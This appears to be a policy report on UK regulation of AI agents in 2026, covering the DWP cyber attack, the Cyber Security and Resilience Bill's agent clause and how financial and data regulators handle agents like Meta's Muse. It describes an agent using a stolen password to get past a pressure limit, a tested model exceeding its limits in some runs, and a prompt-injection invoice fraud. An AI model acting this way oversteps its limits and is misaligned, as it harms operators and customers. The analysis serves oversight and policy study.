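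The final part of the package concerned verification, or checking claims about how a company has developed and tested an AI system. For example, if countries agreed to limit the computing power used to train models, special hardware might record how much a data centre had used without revealing the model. Verification would be useful in an international agreement, but it would do little to help a hospital deal with a rogue agent. The Cabinet Office promised more details of its support for verification "in the coming months".

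### The attack on the Department for Work and Pensions

Six weeks later, the government itself suffered a serious cyber attack. On the evening of Thursday 26 November, staff detected suspicious activity at the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP), which pays pensions and benefits to millions of people. The department took several services offline and confirmed two days later that the incident was a deliberate attack (Pylas, 2026, *UK's biggest-spending government department confirms it was hit by a cyberattack*). It investigated with the NCSC and GC3.

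Payments continued, but self-employed people on Universal Credit, the main working-age benefit, could not report their monthly earnings online and had to visit a jobcentre or give the figures to a case manager by phone. The online service was working again by 7 December, when ministers answered a parliamentary question, *Department for Work and Pensions* (Davies and Greenwood, 2026).

On 30 November Burnham told a committee of MPs that the attackers seemed to have used AI, judging by how fast they moved and what they did. Before he finished the answer he went further and said the government was confirming an "AI-enabled attack". Martin (2026) notes in *Cyberattack on British government was AI-enabled, Prime Minister says* that other parts of government were more careful. Downing Street said the attack's speed and nature "suggested" the use of AI tools, and the Work and Pensions Secretary,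 Pat McFadden, said his department believed attackers had used them.

No official said whether AI had helped human hackers or an agent had carried out the attack by itself. The government did not name a suspect or the agency that had made the assessment. Speed is only indirect evidence of AI involvement, since ordinary automated programs can also spread through a network within minutes. Investigators may well have had better, unpublished evidence. Based on what was public by early December, AI probably played some part, but nobody outside government could tell how large a part.

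Even if an agent did all the work, the attack would not necessarily be a loss of control, because the agent may have done exactly what its user wanted. On the day he described the attack to MPs, Burnham called in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) for countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI systems. The DWP attack is a better argument for stronger cyber defences than for that principle.

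The department said it had no evidence that customers' data had been lost, although some of the affected systems held personal data. Burnham ordered an urgent investigation and a rapid review of every department's defences. Ministers had admitted in January that their approach to securing government systems had failed and that they could not meet their target of protecting every system from known weaknesses by 2030.

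### The National Cyber Action Plan

The government published its *National Cyber Action Plan* (Cabinet Office, 2026) on 9 December, less than two weeks after the attack. The plan, which covers the whole economy, was nearly a year late. *UK's long-awaited National Cyber Action Plan delayed again* (Martin, 2026) reports that ministers first intended to publish it by the end of 2025, postponed it in July when Starmer resigned, and missed another date in November.

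It contains more than 40 measures. The Cabinet Office's *Security Minister issues Call to Action at a moment of “national reckoning”* (2026) gives the most prominence to a ban on ransomware payments, the money criminals demand to unlock a victim's data. The ban will apply to public bodies and providers of critical infrastructure. Medium-sized and large businesses will have to report ransomware attacks. The government will also change the Computer Misuse Act, the main law against hacking, to protect security companies that test other organisations' defences.

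The measures in that summary deal mainly with criminals and hostile states. The security minister, Dan Jarvis, said AI was exposing weaknesses that had existed "for far too long" and that "greater guardrails on AI alone" would not fix them. He is right that better security helps against several dangers, since a hospital that repairs an old flaw closes it to criminals, foreign spies and stray AI agents. But the summary includes no plan for identifying who is running a stray agent or for stopping it. Narayan's officials had been working on both problems, among others, since October.

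The plan also relies heavily on persuasion. Martin reports in *UK launches long-delayed National Cyber Action Plan* that a version Recorded Future News saw before publication contained no new legal obligations apart from the ransomware ban, which it limited to "select" operators of critical infrastructure. The plan encourages businesses to sign up for the NCSC's free warning service and practise recovering from an attack, and larger ones to handle cyber security at board level.

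Earlier appeals of this kind had limited success. When the government launched a cyber security pledge in July 2026, ministers wrote to every company in the FTSE 350, an index of large firms listed in London, and fewer than 15 signed. The government now warns that it "will not hesitate to intervene further" if the country's resilience falls short, but Martin found no explanation of how ministers would judge this.

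## The AI agent clause in the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill

The National Cyber Action Plan mostly asks organisations to improve their defences. The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would require some of them to do so by extending the NIS regime, which sets cyber security rules for essential services. In October 2026 the government added a clause that could give ministers legal powers to investigate when an AI agent escapes control.

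Ministers introduced the Bill in the Commons on 12 November 2025, according to UK Parliament's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill Explanatory Notes* (2025). The first Lords version is dated 17 June 2026, according to UK Parliament's web page *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill*. Peers agreed to the AI agent clause on 26 October at report stage, usually the last chance for major changes in the Lords. The Bill then still needed a third reading in the Lords, the Commons' agreement to the Lords' changes, and royal assent. Until it becomes law, the 2018 regulations apply, and they do not mention AI agents.

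### The NIS regime

The UK made the NIS Regulations in 2018 to implement an EU directive. They cover large operators in energy, transport, health, drinking water and digital infrastructure, as well as the bigger online marketplaces, search engines and cloud computing services. A water company is covered if it supplies at least 200,000 people. An organisation with duties under the regime is called a "regulated person".

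Regulated persons must take appropriate and proportionate measures to protect the computer systems their services depend on, and must report serious incidents within 72 hours. Regulators can inspect them, order improvements and impose fines of up to £17 million.

These duties apply whatever technology an organisation uses. A water company that lets an AI agent control its pumps must already manage the risks. But the regulations do not specify what controls an agent needs, and they require the company to report an agent's misbehaviour only if the effects are serious.

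The EU has since adopted a wider directive, NIS2, which the UK does not have to follow. *The UK's new Cyber Security and Resilience Bill*, a briefing by the law firm Travers Smith, describes the Bill as narrower than NIS2 and less prescriptive about the measures organisations must take.

### What the Bill adds

The Bill brings four more kinds of organisation into the regime:

- Data centres above a certain size, measured by the electrical power their computers can draw.
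- Large load controllers, which manage big flows of electricity to or from smart appliances.
- Medium-sized and large managed service providers, which run IT support or security for other organisations.
- Critical suppliers, which a regulator designates because a regulated organisation depends on them. A firm that sells treatment chemicals to a water company could be one.

Managed service providers matter most for AI agents. The minister told the Lords on 14 July that these providers have "deep access into their customers' systems", according to Westminster Brief's transcript. If a provider used one agent to install updates for 200 customers, a mistake by that agent could affect all of them within minutes.

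The Bill also speeds up incident reporting. A regulated organisation must notify its regulator within 24 hours of learning of a significant incident, send a full notification within 72 hours, and copy both to the incident response team at GCHQ. As introduced, the Bill raised the maximum fine for serious breaches to £17 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is greater. For a company with a turnover of £2 billion, the maximum would be £80 million.

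Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* reports that the government also promised to limit international information sharing under the regime to the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of Britain, the United States, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. British regulators could therefore warn Australia about a stray agent, but could not use this route to warn Japan or Singapore, which belong to the Institute's international testing network.

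Twelve regulators oversee the regime, each in its own sector. Knowing their sectors helps them judge how serious a failure is, but a water company and a hospital may be using the same AI agent. UK Parliament's *Running List of All Amendments in Grand Committee* (2026), which covers changes proposed by 26 August, includes two proposals to replace the twelve with a single Office for Cyber Resilience, one from Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat, and the other from Lord Birt, a former head of the BBC. A single office could more easily notice the same fault in several sectors, but it would take time to set up and would have to recruit or replace specialists from each sector.

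### Why ordinary reporting can miss an agent

The Bill's general reporting rules depend on an incident's effects, such as how many people it affected, for how long and over what area. PauseAI UK (2026), a group that campaigns for a pause in frontier AI development, argued in written evidence to MPs that these rules would miss important AI failures. For example, agents built on the same model could misbehave in the same new way at a port and a hospital, and staff at each could stop them within minutes. If neither incident is serious enough to report, nobody might connect them before a third agent does more damage.

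PauseAI UK also pointed out that the Bill let regulators and the NCSC share incident reports but gave the Institute no right to see them. It proposed requiring companies to consider whether an AI system had failed in a way new to their sector, even if staff had prevented any harm. GCHQ's response team would then pass technical details of AI incidents to the Institute within 72 hours. The group wants to slow AI development, but its case for better reporting does not depend on that aim.

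The Conservative technology spokesman, Ben Spencer, put the first proposal to a Commons committee on 5 February in almost exactly the group's words (TheyWorkForYou, *Clause 15*, 2026). The committee began its line-by-line examination of the bill that day (Westminster Brief, *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill (Third sitting)*, 2026). The proposal was not in the version of the bill that peers were trying to amend in August.

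Baroness Harding, who ran the telecoms company TalkTalk when hackers attacked it in 2015, proposed a much wider duty in August. Regulated organisations would have had to report every near miss and every "cyber threat" within 72 hours. Her definition of a threat covered any potential event that could harm a system or its users. Read literally, it would have included most of the malicious emails a company blocks each day, and regulators would have struggled to pick out the important reports.

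The August version of the Bill already required data centres to report some near misses, defined as incidents that "could have had" a significant impact. Baroness Neville-Jones, a former chair of the Joint Intelligence Committee, wanted to remove those words, but they gave ministers a model for near-miss reporting when they turned to AI agents in October.

### What the clause allows

In his statement of 12 October, Narayan promised to discuss any changes to the Bill with parliamentarians, technical experts and the operators who would have to carry them out. The government tabled its amendment a week later, and the Lords agreed it a week after that. This left little time for discussion, so the later consultation on the details will matter more.

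The clause lets ministers make regulations that give the Secretary of State functions (powers and duties) when a network or information system is compromised and the cause may be that someone has lost oversight or control of an AI agent. It imposes no duties on companies by itself. The word "may" is useful because investigators seldom know the cause at the start. If ministers had to prove first that an agent was responsible, they would need evidence that the powers are meant to obtain.

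A system can probably count as compromised even if nobody has hacked it. A definition that the government tabled in August for another part of the Bill covers anything that compromises a system's "security, availability, functionality or reliability". If the same meaning applies here, ministers could act when a company's own AI agent deletes the company's maintenance records.

The regulations will also have to define how independent software must be to count as an AI agent, and when its operator has lost oversight or control. Ministers will find the second question harder. An operator might have been able to stop an agent at any time but not have been watching it. Regulations limited to agents that nobody could stop would miss this case, which may be the more common one. But if they covered every unexpected action, companies would have to treat ordinary software faults as losses of control.

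The regulations can set penalties. They can also provide for inspectors and let them enter premises, seize material, carry out tests and interview people. For instance, an inspector might interview the employee who gave an agent its instructions, or take a computer that holds a record of the agent's actions.

Investigators will need to test agents because the records may not show why an agent acted as it did. They could recreate the situation and run the agent again, but one run would rarely be enough. In the Institute's exercise with Mythos 5, the model went beyond its limits in nine of 43 runs, or about 21%. If an agent misbehaves at that rate and each run is independent, five runs would miss the problem about 31% of the time and ten runs about 10%. Investigators would therefore need access to the same version of the agent for long enough to repeat the test many times.

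Ministers must consult before they make the regulations, and Parliament must approve them, so the powers are unlikely to be available soon after the Bill becomes law. The Bill itself still has stages to complete.

Leaving so much to regulations is useful because any definition of an AI agent written in 2026 may soon be out of date. But Parliament is agreeing to powers of entry and seizure before it knows exactly when ministers could use them, and it is unlikely to be able to amend the regulations later. The Bill requires a review of how the legislation is working only once every five years. Clement-Jones proposed a review every three years and PauseAI UK every two, but even two years is a long time given that the Institute's cyber results were out of date within one.

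### The four planned measures

A government factsheet, *Agentic AI resilience measures* (November 2026), describes four measures that ministers plan to introduce:

- Security requirements for the use of AI agents.
- Notification when an incident involving an agent occurs.
- Preservation of evidence about the incident.
- Expert review of what happened.

The NCSC's August guidance on limiting and monitoring agents would be a natural starting point for the security requirements. Organisations can currently ignore that guidance, and a legal requirement would change that.

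Notification would deal with part of the problem PauseAI UK identified, provided that companies have to report incidents because of their cause as well as their effects. It would help most if the reports reached the Institute, whose staff are best placed to recognise the same behaviour in another model.

Companies often destroy evidence of an attack without meaning to. The quickest way to restore a service may be to wipe the affected computers and reinstall the software, which can erase the agent's instructions and the record of its actions. The company that supplied the agent or the model may hold other records and delete them on a fixed schedule. A rule on preserving evidence will have to specify who must keep which records and for how long. It should also let a hospital or water company restore its service before investigators have finished.

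Ministers could call on the Institute, which has investigated its own agent incident, for expert review. However, the clause gives functions to the Secretary of State, not to the Institute. Institute staff could advise or take part if ministers asked them to, but they would depend on the Secretary of State's powers.

None of the four measures is an emergency power to switch off an agent. PauseAI UK considered shutdown the most important gap in the original Bill because it did not require organisations to have a way of disabling an AI system before a crisis began, or a fallback for when the system was off. Without a fallback, a company might keep a dangerous system running because the alternative was to stop the service altogether. Ministers could fix both problems through the security requirements, for example by making a water company show each year that its staff can run the pumps without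 the agent.

### A water company's agent

Suppose a water company in England supplies a million people and uses an AI agent to run its pumps when electricity is cheap. One night a pressure limit prevents the agent from using the cheapest schedule. The agent doesn't have permission to change the limit, but it finds an engineer's password in a maintenance file and uses it to change the limit. Water pressure falls in part of a town for three hours. A British software firm supplied the agent, which runs on a model from an American developer.

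The table shows who would have to act if the Bill became law and ministers introduced the four measures.

| Who | Under the Bill's general rules | Under the planned rules on agents |
|---|---|---|
| Water company | Manage the risk in advance; report a significant incident within 24 hours and in full within 72 | Meet the security requirements; notify the incident; preserve evidence |
| Drinking Water Inspectorate, for the Environment Secretary | Receive the report; investigate; take enforcement action if the company broke its duties | Depends on the regulations |
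| NCSC | Receive a copy of the report; offer help | No new power announced |
| Secretary of State | May give directions if national security is at risk | May use inspectors and other powers that the regulations provide |
| Software firm | Has its own duties if it is a managed service provider; a regulator may designate it as a critical supplier | Depends on the regulations |
| Model developer | No duty merely because the agent uses its model | Depends on the regulations |
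| AI Security Institute | No duty or power | May help with expert review if ministers ask |

The company should first stop the agent and restore the pressure limit. It should also revoke the engineer's password and check what else the agent did with it.

The company must then decide whether to report the incident under the general rules. Three hours of low pressure in part of a town may not count as significant. In August, Lloyd, the cyber minister, proposed that essential services also consider whether an incident had compromised any data relating to the service, not just data about its users. The stolen password might count under that wording, but the company could still reasonably conclude that the incident was too small to report.

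The planned notification rule could settle whether the company must report an incident like this. A regulator should worry most that the agent used someone else's password to get around a restriction, and that it might do the same at another company with worse results. If the new rule covers only an incident's effects, the company may again have nothing to report.

The company would have to preserve the agent's instructions, the records of its actions and the maintenance file. It might not have the model's written reasoning, which could show whether the agent understood that it lacked permission. The American developer may have that record, or nobody may have kept it. A sensible company would therefore buy the agent under a contract that gives it access to such records after an incident.

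If the software firm manages the company's systems day to day, it is probably a managed service provider and, if it is large enough, has duties of its own. It is probably not one if it only sold the software. Clement-Jones proposed to make this clearer by excluding firms that sell or support software without continuing administrative access to the customer's systems.

If the company refused to co-operate, inspectors given the powers the clause allows could enter its offices, take the records and question its staff. Under the 2018 regulations, the water regulator can already inspect the company, but only to check whether it has met its cyber security duties. The new powers would let ministers investigate the agent itself, even if the company had done everything the law required.

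### Does the clause reach AI developers abroad?

Two days before the Lords vote, Smith (2026) argued in the UnHerd article *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* that the clause would let Britain regulate AI companies "located anywhere in the world". Ministers could inspect them, test their platforms, require them to test their models and penalise them if they refused. Smith argued that if an energy company or data centre used an AI model, a regulator could treat the model's developer as a critical supplier. Smith said this could also happen if the energy company used an open-weight model.

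The government's factsheet calls the measures narrow, and press reports said that model builders would not automatically be covered.

Smith is right that being based abroad does not exempt a company. According to Travers Smith, the Bill applies to organisations that provide relevant services in the UK, wherever they are established. A regulator can also designate a supplier that has few customers. Lord Ravensdale, a crossbench peer, proposed in August to rule out designation based on a single customer, which would have been unnecessary if the Bill already ruled it out.

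But a regulator has to designate each critical supplier, and the test is narrower than Smith suggests because the Bill as it stands covers only direct suppliers. UK Parliament's *Amendments to Be Moved in Grand Committee* includes a proposal from Lord Arbuthnot and Lord Clement-Jones to cover companies that supply an essential service "directly or through one or more intermediaries". They said this would let regulators look beyond "immediate contractual suppliers".

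This distinction excludes many developers. If a water company buys access to a model from OpenAI, OpenAI is a direct supplier, and a regulator could designate it if the water company depended heavily enough on the model. If the water company buys an agent from a software firm that uses OpenAI's model, the software firm is the direct supplier. A developer that publishes an open-weight model for anyone to download usually has no contract with the water company, so Smith's open-weight example is the weakest.

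Designation would also have less effect than Smith implies. PauseAI UK complained that the Bill imposed no basic duties on critical suppliers when regulators designated them. Ministers would have to make further regulations to create such duties.

A developer could come under the regime in other ways. Google and Microsoft provide large cloud services, which the 2018 regulations already cover, and any developer that runs a big enough data centre in Britain would have duties for it. These duties concern the security of the service and do not give a regulator a general right to test the company's AI models. The list of regulated digital services does not mention AI models. In August, Baroness Kidron and Lord Clement-Jones proposed adding "an AI product or service" to it, to find out whether the government thought they were already covered.

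Smith's account also leaves out the clause's trigger. Ministers could inspect an AI company only after a system had been compromised, possibly because someone had lost control of an agent. Worry about the company's next model would not be enough, so the power is much narrower than one to test models before release.

The clause therefore does not place AI developers around the world under British regulation, but it is narrow only in what triggers it. After an incident, the developer may have the most useful evidence, and ministers could try to write regulations that apply to the developer. They should say in their consultation whether they intend to, and whether a developer would have to answer questions about an agent that another company built with its model.

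Enforcement abroad would be difficult in any case, because British inspectors can enter an office in London but not a data centre in Oregon. A company with British customers and staff would have good reasons to co-operate, but one with neither could probably ignore a penalty.

Smith fears that more regulation would delay British access to the best models, which companies need for defence as well as business. The article cites research by the Centre for the Governance of AI, which found that developers delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in the UK compared with the United States, and 11% in the EU. The figures support the general concern, since the EU has stricter rules. But they do not measure the effect of the clause, which was not yet law, and regulation is not the only cause of delay, as the case of Mythos 5.1 showed.

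The complaint about scrutiny is stronger. The Commons committee examined the Bill line by line in February, but ministers did not propose the clause until October. MPs can still debate it when they consider the Lords' changes, but such debates are usually short.

### Ordering essential services to stop using a supplier

In August the government proposed a separate power that could affect AI companies more directly. It would let ministers order an essential service to stop using a particular supplier's products. The full text is in UK Parliament's August list, under "vendor-related directions".

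Ministers already have a similar power over telecoms networks. In 2022 they used it to order phone companies to remove equipment made by the Chinese manufacturer Huawei from their 5G networks by the end of 2027.

Ministers would first make regulations that name the organisations they could direct, or describe them by type. These could be organisations already regulated for cyber security, others that carry out activities essential to the economy or daily life, or companies that provide goods or services those activities need. Both Houses would normally have to approve the regulations in advance. In urgent cases, ministers could make them immediately, but the regulations would lapse after 28 days, not counting long parliamentary breaks, unless both Houses approved them.

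A minister can give a direction only if they judge that the organisation's use of a supplier's goods, services or facilities creates, or could create, a risk to national security, and that the direction is necessary and proportionate. The direction could forbid the organisation from using or installing a product, or require it to remove, disable or modify one. It must allow a reasonable time for each action.

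Ministers could use the power to remove an AI product. "Goods, services or facilities" is broad enough to include an AI agent, access to a model over the internet, or software with a model built in. The supplier need not be established in Britain. It also need not deal directly with the organisation, so ministers might be able to name the developer of a model inside another company's software. The power is less certain to cover an open-weight model, because the direction must identify a supplier, and a developer could argue that it does not "provide" a model that someone else downloaded, altered and installed.

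The test is whether using an agent could put national security at risk, and the agent would not have to come from a hostile state to meet it. An agent with a fault that might cut off a city's water could meet the test even if its developer were friendly and had acted in good faith, but one that only sent customers the wrong bills would not. Ministers would probably find it easier to ban a Chinese product than an American one, because the United States could respond by restricting British access to its models.

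The order binds only the customer, so if ministers told every large water company to stop using an agent, its developer could still sell it to banks, shops and households. The order would also not stop an agent that had already copied itself to computers elsewhere.

Ministers would have to consult the organisation and the supplier before giving a direction, unless doing so would harm national security. They could also order those involved to keep a direction secret. Otherwise they would have to publish a notice with a summary of the direction and the reasons for it, leaving out anything that would harm national security or cause unreasonable commercial damage. Each year they would report to Parliament on how many directions they had given and in which sectors.

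The August proposals would also let ministers set up a scheme requiring essential services to refer certain contracts for approval. Ministers could use it to examine an AI agent before a company connects it to important equipment, when rejecting it would be much cheaper than removing it later. They would first need further regulations, approved by Parliament, to define which contracts count.

Another August amendment would let the Chancellor of the Duchy of Lancaster, a Cabinet Office minister, give directions under the same powers as a Secretary of State. The minister deciding whether to ban an AI product could then be in the same department as the Institute, whose staff might have tested the product.

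## Sector regulators and AI agents: the case of bank accounts

Ministers will need time to write rules under the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, but several regulators can already act on AI agents under existing laws. Banking was one of the first sectors to test those laws. In November 2026, Barclays, HSBC, Lloyds, Nationwide and NatWest moved to block AI agents from customers' accounts as Meta prepared to launch a personal AI agent, Muse, in the UK.

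### Why the banks moved

Meta launched Muse in Britain on 24 November. *Agente Muse da Meta abre conflito na banca britânica*, Fernandes's summary of reporting by Bloomberg, reports that the agent can manage a user's email, book travel, compare prices and shop, but does not access bank accounts. Meta said it was discussing financial functions with the authorities. The banks were therefore preparing for what Muse might do later, and for other agents. Any agent that controls a web browser could try to log in to a bank if its user gives it the password.

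Banks worry most about who pays when something goes wrong. In early December, David Postings, chief executive of the trade body UK Finance, asked why a bank should carry all the liability if a fraud starts on a technology platform and the platform's AI helps to complete the payment. He wanted platforms to bear a share. The FCA speech *Rethinking regulation for the age of AI* cites UK Finance's estimate that Britain lost almost £1.3 billion to payment fraud in a year. Two-thirds of the cases in which victims made the payment themselves came through social media and messaging platforms. That supports Postings's complaint about platforms, but the criminals in those cases fooled people directly, so the figures do not show how much fraud AI agents will add.

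The banks cannot block every agent. In 2017 the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), which enforces competition and consumer law, ordered the nine largest banks to give authorised outside firms secure access to accounts when the customer agrees. The five banks now blocking agents were all among the nine. The Payment Services Regulations 2017 put a similar duty on other banks, which may refuse an authorised firm only for justified reasons connected with unauthorised or fraudulent access. A bank can block an agent that logs in with a customer's password, but if Meta or a partner obtained authorisation to start payments for customers, the bank would probably have to give it access.

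### A payment that goes wrong

Suppose a householder lets an agent pay any bill below £1,000. A fraudster emails an invoice that looks like the plumber's but contains hidden text telling the agent to use new bank details, a trick security specialists call prompt injection. The agent sends the fraudster £900. *AI is Becoming a Fraud Intermediary. Are Payment Rules Ready?*, an article from the defence and security think tank RUSI, describes the same fraud against a very small business, which has largely the same rights to a refund as an individual.

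The householder might first argue that she never authorised the payment. Under the Payment Services Regulations, a bank must refund an unauthorised payment, normally by the end of the next working day. The bank will answer that she did authorise it, because customers can consent in advance and she told the agent to pay her bills. She can reply that nobody could sensibly read her consent to pay the plumber as consent to pay whoever wrote the hidden text. RUSI points out that permission to pay known suppliers using verified payment details is much narrower than permission to choose who gets the money. The regulations do not make clear which of these permissions a customer gives when she sets up an agent.

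Natalie Lewis, a partner at the law firm Travers Smith whom Fernandes quotes, thinks the main obstacle is the assumption that a human authorises each payment. Her view is slightly too strong given the rule on advance consent, but it fits the security checks well. Banks normally have to confirm a customer's identity with two separate proofs, such as a password and a code sent to the customer's phone. If an agent can read both, the check no longer shows that the customer is present.

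If the payment counts as authorised, the householder can claim under the rules on authorised push payment fraud, in which a criminal tricks someone into sending money. Since October 2024 banks have had to reimburse victims up to £85,000, with the sending and receiving banks splitting the cost equally. A bank may deduct up to £100, so the householder would get at least £800.

For these rules to apply, the fraudster must "manipulate, deceive or persuade" a consumer, but this fraudster deceived a piece of software. A regulator could decide that deceiving a customer's agent counts as deceiving the customer. That seems the fairer reading, since the criminal was after her money and she had no chance to spot the trick. A bank could insist on the literal reading, that the customer herself must be deceived. It can also refuse a claim if the customer was grossly negligent, for instance by ignoring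 a specific warning that a payment looked fraudulent. If the bank shows that warning to an agent and the agent clicks past it, it is unclear under the rules whether the customer ignored it.

A mistake by the agent could leave the householder worse off than a fraud would. If the agent misreads a genuine invoice and pays a stranger, the reimbursement rules do not apply because there was no fraud. A bank that sent the money to the account number it received has made the payment correctly, although it must make reasonable efforts to recover the money. The stranger has no right to keep it, but the householder may have to go to court to get it back.

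She could also claim against the company that supplied the agent. The Consumer Rights Act 2015 requires businesses that sell services to consumers to use reasonable care and skill, and they cannot exclude that duty in their terms. But she would have to show that the supplier had been careless, and even careful developers have not eliminated prompt injection. She also could not count on the Financial Ombudsman Service, which settles disputes free of charge and can order a bank to pay compensation. It hears complaints about financial businesses, so it cannot consider a complaint about a technology company that offers no regulated financial service.

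Her position would improve if the supplier were an authorised payment firm. Her bank would still have to refund an unauthorised payment first, but could then recover the money from the supplier if the supplier was at fault. This is close to the loss-sharing that Postings proposes. However, this protection depends on the supplier seeking authorisation, and it does not help when the payment counts as authorised.

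### What each regulator could demand

Four regulators could take an interest in the householder's £900 payment, each for a different reason. Ofcom, the communications regulator, has powers over some chatbots but probably none over this payment.

| Regulator | Whom it can question | What it could ask for | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| FCA | Banks and anyone offering regulated financial services | Records of the payment; controls on agents; proof of authorisation | Unlimited fine; two years in prison for operating without authorisation |
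| Bank of England | Banks, and technology suppliers that the Treasury designates as critical | Evidence that the bank could cope with a fault or attack affecting many customers | Unlimited fine for a bank; public censure or restrictions for a supplier |
| Information Commission | Organisations that use personal data | What the agent read and how the supplier protected it | £17.5 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is greater |
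| CMA | Businesses that deal with consumers | Contract terms and advertising claims | 10% of worldwide turnover |

Meta's revenue was about $200 billion in 2025, so its maximum fine would be about $8 billion under data protection law and $20 billion under consumer law. Actual British fines have been far smaller.

#### The Financial Conduct Authority

The FCA's *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026), published on 24 November, sets out what it expects of firms. Albu's *FCA sets out expectations for agentic AI in financial services* (2026) says that a regulated firm and its senior managers remain responsible for an AI system whether they built it or bought it. When customers bring their own agents, the firm should work out how to recognise an agent, what the customer has allowed it to do and how the customer can get help. It should also consider whether to accept payments from agents. The FCA has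 thus left banks to decide whether to block agents, provided they respect the rules on access.

The FCA's power over the agent's supplier depends on what the agent does. A company may need authorisation if its agent makes payments, arranges credit or gives financial advice. Explaining how pensions work is unlikely to require authorisation, but a recommendation to move a particular pension into a particular fund may be regulated advice. According to The News International's *Meta’s Muse launch in Britain puts AI agents under UK regulatory spotlight* (2026), the FCA warned on the day Muse launched that calling a business a technology provider does not exempt it.

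Colin Payne, the FCA's head of innovation, revealed that Meta had declined the FCA's request to test Muse jointly before the agent's launch (Stenlund, 2026, *Meta sa nej till test av AI-agent*). The FCA has little basis for ordering such a test while Muse avoids regulated activities. The Institute faces the same limit with every model, since it also relies on developers agreeing to tests.

On 30 November the FCA published examples of good and poor practice. O'Hanlon (2026) reported in *FCA says consumer control is vital for agentic AI* that the regulator advised that agents need clear limits to protect consumers. The FCA also plans a framework covering an agent's identity, the authority a customer delegates to it, and who is accountable for what it does, according to PYMNTS's *UK's FCA Plans Regulatory Framework for Agentic Finance* (2026). The payment rules are vague on these subjects.

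The plan is slightly at odds with the FCA's general policy on AI, which is to rely on existing frameworks without "extra regulations". The Mills Review, which the FCA commissioned, reached a similar view in July. It recommended neither AI-specific regulation nor wholesale reform, according to the law firm Freshfields (2026). The plan is compatible with the FCA's policy if the framework only explains current law. But the rule on consent is in regulations that ministers made, so FCA guidance can interpret it but not replace it.

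#### The Bank of England

The Bank of England supervises the safety of banks through its Prudential Regulation Authority. A single lost payment would not concern it, but a fault in an agent that a million people use might, because the agent could send many wrong payments in an hour. Agents that work properly could also cause trouble. If many of them moved their users' savings whenever another bank offered a better rate, a bank could lose deposits much faster than it had planned for.

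So far the Bank's warnings have concerned cyber attacks more than customers' agents. On 15 May it joined the FCA and the Treasury in calling on firms to prepare for "faster and more disruptive frontier AI-driven attacks" (Panayi, in *FCA calls on firms to plan for frontier AI cyber risks*). They asked firms to act on governance, on finding and fixing weaknesses, and on risks from suppliers. In November the Bank warned about frontier models again, and it and the FCA issued guidance on cyber resilience for financial firms.

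The Bank of England can require a bank to hold more capital or stop a line of business. With the FCA, it can also supervise technology suppliers whose failure might threaten financial stability, once the Treasury has designated them. If enough banks came to depend on one developer's model, the Treasury could designate that developer. The regulators could then demand information from it and set rules for the services it provides to financial firms. This power would not cover a developer whose agent only the banks' customers use.

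#### The Information Commission

The Information Commission has replaced the single Information Commissioner and is still known as the ICO. After the mistaken payment, it could ask the supplier what the agent had read in the householder's inbox and whether the supplier had taken reasonable steps against hidden instructions. It could also order the supplier to stop using personal data in a particular way. For an agent that works by reading its user's email, such an order would in effect shut down the service in Britain.

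The ICO's *Statement on UK launch of Meta Muse* (2026) is much milder. The ICO's chief executive, Paul Arnold, said it had been "clear with Meta" before the launch that users and the wider public must be able to understand and control how Muse uses their data. Meta agreed to a voluntary monitoring and reporting scheme. The ICO can demand information, so Meta had more reason to agree to the scheme than to the FCA's test. A voluntary scheme may bring information sooner than a formal notice, which a company can appeal, but Meta could leave the scheme without breaking the law.

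On 8 October the ICO announced that ten large AI developers had made, or promised to make, changes to how they handle personal data. Richard Nevinson, its director of technology regulation, said of agents that "autonomy is not an excuse for poor compliance" (Stan (2026), in *ICO secures data changes from 10 AI developers, turns to AI agents*). The ICO also opened a six-week call for evidence to help it write guidance and a statutory code on agents. In the same announcement, it conceded that current ways of training models make it technically difficult to comply with data protection law, and said it was raising this with the government (Neely (2026), in *AI agents*).

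#### The Competition and Markets Authority

The CMA would look at what the supplier promised. If the supplier advertised an agent as safe with money but hid a term making users responsible for every mistake, it might have broken consumer law. Since April 2025 the CMA has been able to decide this without first going to court, and it can fine a business and order it to compensate customers.

Meta changed Muse's terms of use in talks with the CMA before the launch, according to Radar Digital's *Meta Muse arrives in the UK after changes required by the CMA* (2026). The CMA did not say which clauses had changed, so users cannot tell whether the changes affect who pays for the agent's mistakes. On launch day, the CMA issued a reminder that consumer law applies to agents. Faisal's *UK Regulators Put Meta's Muse on Notice on Launch Day* (2026) describes this statement and those of two other regulators.

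The CMA could also examine the banks, because competition law generally forbids rivals from agreeing to shut out a new competitor. Five banks that make similar decisions in the same month have not necessarily agreed anything, since each faces the same losses. But they may also share a motive to shut out agents that compare accounts, because all of them could lose customers.

### Ofcom and chatbots

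Ofcom can act against some AI services directly. The Online Safety Act 2023 covers services where users share content with one another, search services and services that publish pornography. In November 2024 Ofcom explained that a chatbot can fall into any of these groups. Examples include a site where people share chatbots they have made and a chatbot that searches several websites to answer a question.

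The company behind such a service must assess and reduce the risk that users will come across illegal content. Ofcom can demand information, order changes and fine a company up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. In serious cases it can ask a court to order payment companies to stop dealing with a service, or internet providers to block it. These orders bind other companies, so they can work even if the service's owner is abroad and ignores Ofcom.

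Fraud is one of the offences the Act covers. RUSI reports that after the shoe company Russell & Bromley went into administration in January 2026 and its website closed, criminals set up copies of the site. In June, a scam-checking service found that ChatGPT was including some of these copies in its answers to shoppers. If ChatGPT's search function counts as a search service under the Act, Ofcom could ask how OpenAI had assessed that risk. Ofcom could do little for the householder, because the false invoice arrived by ordinary email, which the Act exempts.

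The Act was less clear about chatbots that talk to one user at a time and do not search the web. In January 2026, Ofcom opened an investigation into the social network X over sexualised images of real people that the chatbot Grok had produced. It could investigate X because users shared the images there, but it said the Act's treatment of chatbots meant it could not investigate the making of illegal images in the separate Grok service.

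In February the government announced it would close this gap by putting all chatbot providers under the Act's duties on illegal content. That would let Ofcom act against a chatbot whether or not it searches the web or lets users share what it produces. But the duties would still be about content, and an agent that sends money to the wrong person or breaks into a company's network to finish a task may never show its user anything illegal.

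### How the regulators work together

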